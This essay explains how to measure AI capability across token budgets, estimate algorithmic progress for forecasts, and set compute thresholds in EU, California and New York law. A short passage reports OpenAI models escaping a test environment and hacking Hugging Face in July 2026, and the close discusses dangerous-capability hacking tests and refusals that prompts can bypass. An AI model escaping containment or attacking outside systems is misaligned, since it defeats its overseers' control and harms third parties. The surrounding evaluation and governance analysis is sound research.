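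Large budgets don't help if there are too few long tasks to use them on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's first collection took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR has since enlarged the collection but warns that measurements above 16 hours are still unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that paying two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would easily cost over a million dollars.

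Trends are more robust than single measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis didn't vary the token limit, and varying it changed the trend in AISI's tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

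Johnson's objection to known targets also applies to feedback, since many users have no grader. The curve with feedback is right only for tasks where users can easily check the answer, and other tasks need the curve without it. Combining the two, as in the 11.9 points for Humanity's Last Exam, gives a result that applies to no actual user.

Hidden reasoning makes budgets hard to match across developers. OpenAI does not publish how many reasoning tokens its settings allow, and Kapoor and colleagues found that providers count tokens differently and sometimes replace the model behind an unchanged name. Testers can still count the tokens billed, and the horizontal axis should show that count rather than the name of the setting, because "high effort" from two developers is not the same budget.

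Dollar figures go out of date, but anyone with the token counts can recalculate them at current prices. Kapoor and colleagues used the prices of 24 September 2025, when a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Leaving out costs altogether is also a problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that METR's results omit the cost of the work, which may have grown exponentially along with the time horizons. If so, part of the trend reflects larger spending.

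### Making a budget curve

1. Choose the largest limit to suit the claim, and add smaller limits at equal ratios, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 million tokens.
2. Write down the protocol, including the number of submissions, the feedback, the rules for stopping a run and whether the best or the final answer counts.
3. Make at least five runs per task at the largest limit, and record the tokens used at every submission.
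4. For each limit, calculate the share of runs that had succeeded by then. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because runs of the same task resemble one another.
5. If the agent knows its limit, make separate runs at one or two smaller limits and check that they match the curve.
6. Calculate the growth over the last doubling, with its confidence interval. If the curve may still be rising, report the last score as "at least".
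7. Publish separate curves with and without feedback, along with the token records.

### Comparing two model generations

Testers should run both models on the same tasks, with the same protocol and range of token budgets. In an invented test of 100 tasks, the old model scores 30% and the new one 34% at 1 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, they score 36% and 60%. The tester should report both gaps, 4 points at the smaller budget and 24 points at the larger one.

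In the plateau test, the old model gained 0.2 points over the last doubling of compute and the new one gained 4, or 0.7 and 13 points per tenfold increase. The old model has levelled off and the new one hasn't, so the gap would probably be wider at 20 million tokens.

The tester can then compare how much compute the two models need to reach the same score. If the old model needs 4 million tokens to score 35% and the new one needs 1.1 million, the new model is 3.6 times as efficient at that score.

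How much the 24-point gain helps a user depends on how it divides between reach (which tasks a model can solve at all) and reliability (how often it succeeds on them). Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, and the old model can solve 45 of them, each in 80% of runs, which gives its 36%. A new model that can solve 75 tasks with the same reliability would score 60%. So would a model that can solve only 60 tasks but never fails on them. A user with a reliable checker who makes two runs per task would solve an average of 72 tasks with the 75-task model and 60 with the 60-task model. A user with one run and no checker would get the same average score from both, but could predict the 60-task model's failures because it always fails on the same tasks.

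Finally, the tester should list the tasks on which the new model does worse, because an average doesn't show them. In AISI's tests, these were roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

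## Estimate algorithmic progress for forecasts

Comparing two model generations gives a single ratio, but forecasters want a yearly rate. They also want to know how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more compute, because one could slow down while the other continues. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result.

### Old and new solvers on the same machine

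Operations researchers can separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress by experiment. If they run an old program and a new one on the same machine and the same set of test problems, any difference in running time comes from the programs. Running one program on an old machine and a new one measures the hardware gain.

In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and Vanaret estimated the speedups from hardware and from algorithms separately for linear and mixed-integer programs. On average, hardware had become about 20 times as fast. Algorithms had become about 9 times as fast for linear programs, for a total speedup of about 180, and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs, for a total speedup of about 1,000.

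Koch and colleagues warn that the speedups vary greatly between instances and that the averages considerably understate the algorithmic gain. Today's programs can solve in seconds many instances that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, and these instances have no speedup ratio. Suppose a new program solves four instances in 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The old one needs 100 and 1,000 seconds for the first two and does not solve the other two within 24 hours. The geometric mean speedup is 22 on the two instances that both programs solved. Counting each failure as 24 hours raises it to 236, which is still a lower bound.

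The two gains can also depend on each other. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine and 50 seconds on the new one, while the new program takes 40 seconds on the old machine and 1 second on the new one. The new program is then 25 times as fast as the old program on the old machine and 50 times as fast on the new machine, perhaps because only the new program can use several processor cores at once. The total speedup is 1,000 times, but the algorithm's share of it depends on which machine is used to compare the programs.

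Some estimates for mixed-integer programs are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a machine-independent speedup of 780,000 between 1991 and 2015, or about 76% a year, compared with about 22% a year for Koch and colleagues' factor of 50. The larger figure covers the 1990s, when progress was very fast, and it multiplies together the gains from successive releases of two commercial programs, CPLEX and Gurobi. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, discuss a 21-year series of this kind and point out that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. But the benchmark's time limit understated the gains, because it cut short the slow runs of the early programs.

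A "time leap" test counts solved instances, so it doesn't need the missing ratios. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran satisfiability programs from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of instances, so twenty years of better algorithms had helped about as much as twenty years of better machines.

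### Fixed targets for neural networks

Hernandez and Brown applied the fixed-target design to image recognition. They counted the FLOP that later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 1/44 as many FLOP as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Because AlexNet had already reached the target, they had a starting figure and no unsolved instances to deal with. But the result covers only one fairly easy target.

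*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates progress without reruns. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text, then fitted a statistical model of performance, compute and time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3).

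Published results are weaker evidence than reruns because developers with more compute may also have better methods, and a statistical model can't easily separate the two effects. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could substantially bias the estimate in either direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The essay concedes that the statistical model wrongly assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

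### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to measure progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 published or in-house scores. They assume that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ[α_b × (C_m − D_b)], where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

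C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model whose capability is 0.55 units above the difficulty scores 75%. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To separate algorithms from compute, they write capability as a function of training compute F:

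C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate has two steps:

1. Find k from families of models that share one training recipe but differ in size, so that only compute changes. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, give an average k of 0.168.
2. Use this k to calculate b for every model with a known training compute. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

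The range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50, mostly because k is estimated from so few models. The factor is about 4 with the k from Llama 2 (0.20) and about 20 with the k from Llama 3.1 (0.12). A smaller k means that compute explains less of the progress, so more of it is attributed to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues also looked directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. Those estimates varied from 2 to 400 times a year depending on the capability range, and each fit used only a few models.

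The equation has no term for inference compute, so a model that scores higher because it reasons for longer is counted as having better training methods, even though the user pays for the extra tokens. This affects estimates for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models became the top scorers. Budget curves would separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better training methods, but most published scores come without the token counts needed to draw them.

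### Gains that grow with compute

All the estimates so far treat an improvement as a fixed factor. If a method halves the compute needed for a small model, they assume that it also halves the compute for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with controlled experiments. They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C):

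the new method with C ÷ f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP

One study began with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. A newer way of encoding word positions was worth a factor of 1.44, and the Adam training algorithm was worth a factor of 1.67 over an older one. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2.

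Restoring four old components one at a time reduced efficiency by factors that multiply to 3.55, but restoring all four together reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. (Comparing individual runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the original. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will probably overstate the total.

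They then trained a modern Transformer, an older Transformer and an LSTM at a range of sizes. The LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, was a leading design for language until the Transformer appeared in 2017. They measured how far each model's prediction error was above an estimated minimum. Using ten times the compute cut this excess error by 19% for both Transformers and 14% for the LSTM. The components added since 2017 therefore shifted the curve of error against compute without making it much steeper, while the move from LSTMs to Transformers made it steeper. The Transformer needed an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one.

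The gain from a second change also depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger networks. In 2022, a DeepMind team working on a model called Chinchilla found that the network and its training text should grow in equal proportion. At large scales, developers who follow the older advice lose more efficiency as compute increases.

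Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The first two changes, both scale-dependent, account for ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360), or 88%, of the extrapolated gain.

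The total is less than the factor of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2024 estimate. The real gap may be larger, since a halving every 8 months would give a factor of about 93,000 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

The 88% figure is much less certain than the finding that the curves have different slopes. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Varying the difference in slope by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes still account for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues searched for learning rates in the same way for every design, which meets the rule of equal tuning. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have published very little about scaling up LSTMs, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap.

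They also didn't test training data, and better data may be the main source of progress. Epoch AI's essay favours this explanation for the past year, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that rise. The essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute.

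The estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | One fixed target in image recognition | 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit to published results | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Controlled runs, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
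| Epoch AI | Judgement, including training after the main run | 10 times (2 to 50) |

The rows cover different years and kinds of improvement, so averaging them would make little sense.

### A gain that depends on scale

Suppose a new training method has this compute-equivalent gain over an old one:

f(C) = (C ÷ 10^20)^0.2

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain | New method's compute for the same result |
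|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10^18 |
| 10^20 | 1 | 10^20 |
| 10^22 | 2.5 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 10^25 | 10 | 10^24 |

A laboratory that tested the method at 10^18 FLOP would reject it, because at that scale it needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. A forecaster who measured a 2.5-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and applied it at 10^25 FLOP, where the gain is tenfold, would understate the gain by a factor of four. Applying the tenfold gain to a small developer training at 10^22 FLOP would overstate it by the same factor.

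The gain also depends on which method's compute C refers to. If the new method gets 10^25 FLOP, the old one needs 1.8 × 10^26 to match it, so the gain is 18 rather than 10. In terms of the new method's compute, the formula is (C ÷ 10^20)^0.25. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the fitted curves put the older Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 230 if the LSTM gets 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and at about 1,400 if the Transformer does. The published factors of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, which is close to the second figure, although f(C) is defined in terms of the old method's compute, here the LSTM's.

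Suppose that developers have all adopted the new method and increase their training compute by a factor of 4.5 each year. Even if nobody invents anything, their algorithms seem to improve by a factor of 4.5^0.25, or 46%, every year when measured against the old method, but not at all when measured against the new one. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers rises 63% a year compared with LSTMs and 0% compared with ordinary Transformers.

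### How forecasts use effective compute

Forecasters usually combine hardware and algorithms in one quantity:

effective compute = physical training compute × software efficiency relative to a base year

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI, and counted expected algorithmic progress as extra training compute. Her median date for such an AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, also multiply software efficiency by training compute, and add the effect of AI speeding up research.

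Ho, Denain and colleagues attribute 0.30 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress to algorithms and data. The other 0.25 would take about 4.5 times as much training compute each year (e^(0.25 ÷ 0.168)). Algorithms and data multiply effective compute by a further 6, so it grows 27 times a year (4.5 × 6) and about 20,000 times in three years.

If compute keeps growing at the same rate, the uncertainty in the factor of 6 barely changes the capability forecast for next year. With the Llama 2 value of k, compute adds 0.30 units a year and algorithms add 0.26, for a total of 0.56. With the Llama 3.1 value, compute adds 0.18 and algorithms add 0.40, for a total of 0.58.

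The forecasts diverge when compute growth changes. If training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 0.26 units a year by the first estimate and 0.40 by the second. Progress would slow further if some of the gains depended on scale. For example, a forecaster might measure software progress of 3x a year, of which a factor of 1.46 came from using the method in the last example at ever larger scales. If compute then stopped growing, extrapolating the 3x rate would predict a 27x gain over three years, but the remaining factor of 2.06 a year would compound to only about 9x.

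The same issue affects the debate about whether a software explosion is possible, in which AI systems would rapidly improve their own software without additional chips. If the largest gains appear only at larger scales, a shortage of compute would limit this feedback loop. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale dependence could count for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

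### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes one of the most detailed models, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It estimated the effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work and the other on AI companies' revenue.

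The August version measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method with different units. It assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points, and that better software currently adds points at a constant rate. A software improvement is therefore worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments call into question. The August version also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

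The AI Futures Project acknowledges some of these weaknesses in its August update. It says effective compute has no meaning without a measure of capability, and calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". It also changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made the fastest scenarios less likely. The change delays improvements but doesn't make their size depend on scale.

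The index has since risen faster than the model's trend. The August version put the current level at 161 points and growth at 15 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. At the model's rate, that 13-point rise would have taken about ten months. The index can't show whether the extra points came from larger training runs, better methods or longer reasoning.

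In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-times speedup from AI alone. Even in the version of their model with the fastest predicted progress, the probability of a speedup that large by November had been below 4%.

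They kept the model and its parameters, and selected the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers is February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May to be only 1.2 times, the median date moved later. Simple extrapolations without the full model give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

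Selecting simulations in this way updates the parameters but keeps the formula. If the formula is wrong about scale, the selected simulations may match the 1.7 for the wrong reason and become inaccurate later. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why their model's forecast had been off and reached no strong conclusions. The February date depends on the formula, but the general forecast of rapid progress doesn't, since the simple extrapolations also put the milestone within about two years.

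It would be useful to run the model with a gain that depends on compute and see how far the dates move. The result depends partly on chip supply. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This figure covers the whole industry, and a developer can still increase its largest training run faster by giving it a bigger share of compute.

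### Objections to reruns

Reruns are costly at the largest scales. By the earlier estimate for H100 chips at 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour, and nobody will spend that on an outdated design. Checking Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation would be much cheaper. An LSTM run at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, or about $18,000. The true cost would be several times higher because LSTMs use these chips inefficiently and need tuning, but a university group could still afford it. Even LSTM runs at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would replace much of the extrapolation with data.

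Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Ho, Denain and colleagues could estimate k only from model families with known training compute, and Meta has since stopped publishing such details. Outsiders also have too little data on the compute that developers use after the main training run, for example to teach a model to reason. Developers could provide the missing evidence without revealing their training recipes by training last year's method and this year's at several scales and publishing only the ratios, though outsiders would have to trust that both methods were tuned well.

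The most basic objection is that older methods may be unable to match some new abilities. No feasible amount of compute would make an LSTM solve a research-level mathematics problem, so the compute-equivalent gain for that task is unknown and perhaps infinite. Koch and colleagues had the same problem with instances that old solvers could not finish. A forecaster can report a lower bound on the gain, or hold compute fixed and report how much more the new method can do. Neither gives a factor by which to multiply compute, so a forecast of effective compute will miss this progress unless its measure of capability includes tasks that only the newer systems can solve.

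### Measuring a gain for use in a forecast

1. Choose an old and a new method with complete public recipes, and give both the same tuning effort.
2. Train each at four or more compute levels, spread over at least a factor of 1,000, on the same data.
3. Fit a curve to each method and calculate the gain at several levels, stating whether C is the old or the new method's compute.
4. Test all the changes together as well as one at a time, and use the combined result as the total.
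5. Mark any gain beyond the largest run as an extrapolation, and show how it changes if the difference in slope is 25% smaller or larger.
6. In the forecast, enter the gain as a function of compute and run a case in which compute stops growing.

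## Set compute thresholds and read capability tests for governance

By December 2026, the EU, California and New York had all written FLOP figures into law. These figures are harder to revise than estimates of algorithmic progress, which forecasters can update whenever new data arrive.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Providers in the lower tier mainly have to document their models and follow copyright rules. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model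 poses no such risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They set the lower tier's threshold at 10^23 FLOP (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). The Commission's draft a few months earlier had proposed 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

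A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a higher threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and send the state summaries of the risks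 from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a shorter transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose training compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can write detailed rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

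| Threshold | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | Documentation and copyright duties |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security |
| 10^26 operations | California; New York from 2027 | Disclosures and incident reports |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | California; New York from 2027 | A published risk framework as well |

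Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the laws in the table requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

The EU and California treat modified models differently. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model in California. If a second company does the extra training instead, it isn't a provider in the EU, because it added only 22% of the original compute. It doesn't seem to be a frontier developer in California either, because the definition requires a developer to use more than 10^26 operations itself. On a plain reading, neither company would be a frontier developer, although the model would still be a frontier model.

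### The case for counting training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, so it knows its duties in advance. Counting compute costs less than testing a model, and outsiders can check the figure against chips, electricity and bills. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold usually gets a weaker model.

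Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out the models that need a closer look, not to determine which safety measures a model needs. A filter can be crude if the next step is cheap. Suppose that 40 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and six of them are dangerous, while only ten exceed 10^26 and three of those are dangerous. If testing a model costs $500,000, setting the threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26 adds $15 million in testing costs and finds three more dangerous models. A legislator might well accept that price. If exceeding the threshold instead led to a ban or a licence requirement, the lower threshold would impose it on 27 more harmless models.

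### The case against

Sara Hooker (not the Hooker who wrote *Testing Heuristics*) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a few years ago. Developers can also improve a model without adding much training compute, for example by letting it reason for longer or use tools.

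In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave strong evidence for this view. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main training run. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, because McCandlish said only "most".

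In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and McCandlish could both be right if Anthropic's rivals use much more compute than Anthropic does. McCandlish says Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he has no access to their figures.

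So two of the claimed advantages have held up less well than the others. Developers know their training compute in advance, but outsiders have not been able to measure it from public information. A regulator with legal powers to demand the records could measure it.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, is a further problem. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and writes 5 trillion tokens of training text. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, the writing takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on this text takes 6 × 10^23. The student's compute depends on what the rule counts:

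- 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training
- 2.6 × 10^24 with the compute for writing the text
- 3.3 × 10^25 with the teacher's training as well

Only the last figure is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Counting synthetic data generation, as the AI Act's recitals do, gives the middle figure. New York's original bill separately covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. California's definition, which New York later adopted, has no such clause.

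Inference compute also affects capability. The law treats a model the same whether its users use 10,000 tokens on a task or 100 million, but McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens alone raised scores on some benchmarks by more than 10 points.

Defenders can answer most of these points by lowering the threshold. McCandlish himself concludes that it should be lower, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. A company with a smaller, distilled model would still fall below the threshold, but such a model usually has to learn from a large one, whose developer would be covered. The reply about inference is weaker, because nobody can limit how much compute each user spends on a model once its parameters are public, as a developer can when it runs the model on its own servers.

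Some people oppose lowering the threshold. Sacks argued that Anthropic's draft bill, which sets it at 10^25, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). At the earlier rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The objection is much weaker if the heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have high revenue, as they do in California.

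### A law that missed its first big case

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53, California's AI safety law, didn't cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

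McCandlish blames the 10^26 threshold for this incident not being reportable, but lowering the threshold might not have been enough. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators had also narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

In November the governor's office published further recommendations, which are not law, for baseline standards, independent testing at every stage and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

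### Five borrowed rules

The rules of experimental algorithmics can make the measurements behind a threshold more reliable, though some would help more than others. They can't determine how much risk a legislator should accept.

A fixed counting rule with an error range is the easiest to adopt, and the EU is already most of the way there. The Commission's guidelines let a provider use any method of estimation that it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported estimate E, the true value should then lie between 0.7E and 1.3E. With a threshold of 10^25, this gives three ranges:

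| Reported estimate | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 0.77 × 10^25 | Below the line even if the estimate is 30% too low |
| 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25 | Could be on either side |
| Above 1.43 × 10^25 | Above the line even if the estimate is 30% too high |

The 30-day run on 10,000 H100 chips from the discussion of units used about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, which falls in the middle range. A regulator should treat models in that range as covered unless the developer's records show otherwise. The rule must also specify whether failed runs, synthetic data and a teacher model's training count, since the total in the distillation example changed by a factor of more than 50 depending on what was counted, far more than a 30% error range can cover.

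Estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to support a formula for adjusting the threshold. Suppose the aim is to keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^26 FLOP two years ago. Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result falls include factors of 2.1 and 10 a year. The first rate would put the threshold at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP today and the second at 10^24, a 23-fold difference.

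Legislators also have to decide whether a compute threshold should follow a fixed level of danger or the frontier. A threshold tied to danger moves down as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the leading models moves up as developers increase compute. At the growth rate of 4.5 times a year used in the forecasting section, the latter would rise from 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 in two years. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) favours a definition that moves with the frontier. SB 53 asks for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier", but its findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), also warn that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

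Test results are a better basis than a formula for adjusting the threshold. Each year the regulator could find the least training compute used by any model that showed a dangerous ability, and set the threshold below that amount. If that model used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave a fourfold margin.

The EU can adjust its threshold more easily than California can. The AI Act lets the Commission change it by delegated act, without passing a new law. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power.

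The third rule would improve governance more than the other four. Testers should run capability tests up to a stated budget and report censored runs as "not shown", never as "safe". This requires only honest wording, and it stops a developer from using a small budget to get a reassuring result.

Matched budgets matter when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market. Suppose both models complete about a fifth of a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens each, but with 50 million tokens the old one completes a quarter and the new one half. Only the comparison at the smaller budget would support release. The opposite mistake is to compare the new model's score at 50 million tokens with the old model's published score at 1 million, which exaggerates the increase in risk. Evaluators therefore need to be able to retest the old model, but its developer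 may have withdrawn it.

An independent body should hold the test library, because a developer that writes its own tests can train on them, deliberately or not. California made a start in September 2026, when the governor signed a law that creates a framework for certifying independent verification organisations (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). A companion law sets up a registry of AI auditors, but the registry need not be fully running until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

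An independent body would still have to send its questions to the developer's servers, where they could be logged, unless it had the model's parameters or a contract that banned logging. It would also have to keep tests on biological weapons secret for reasons unrelated to contamination. I still expect independent testing to improve the evidence, because the developer now often chooses the test, the budget and the wording of the result.

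### A failed test at 1 million tokens

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed a test of a dangerous ability. In the test, the model tries to break into a simulated company network by completing 32 steps in order. The developer allowed 1 million tokens per attempt and wants to release the model.

Anyone who has to judge that decision needs to know:

1. How many attempts the model made, and how each one ended. A handful of failures proves little.
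2. How far the model got in each attempt, not only whether it finished.
3. What happened at larger budgets, and whether the curve was still rising at the last one.
4. Whether the developer tested a version without safety training, since a refusal measures willingness and a thief or a clever prompt may get round it.
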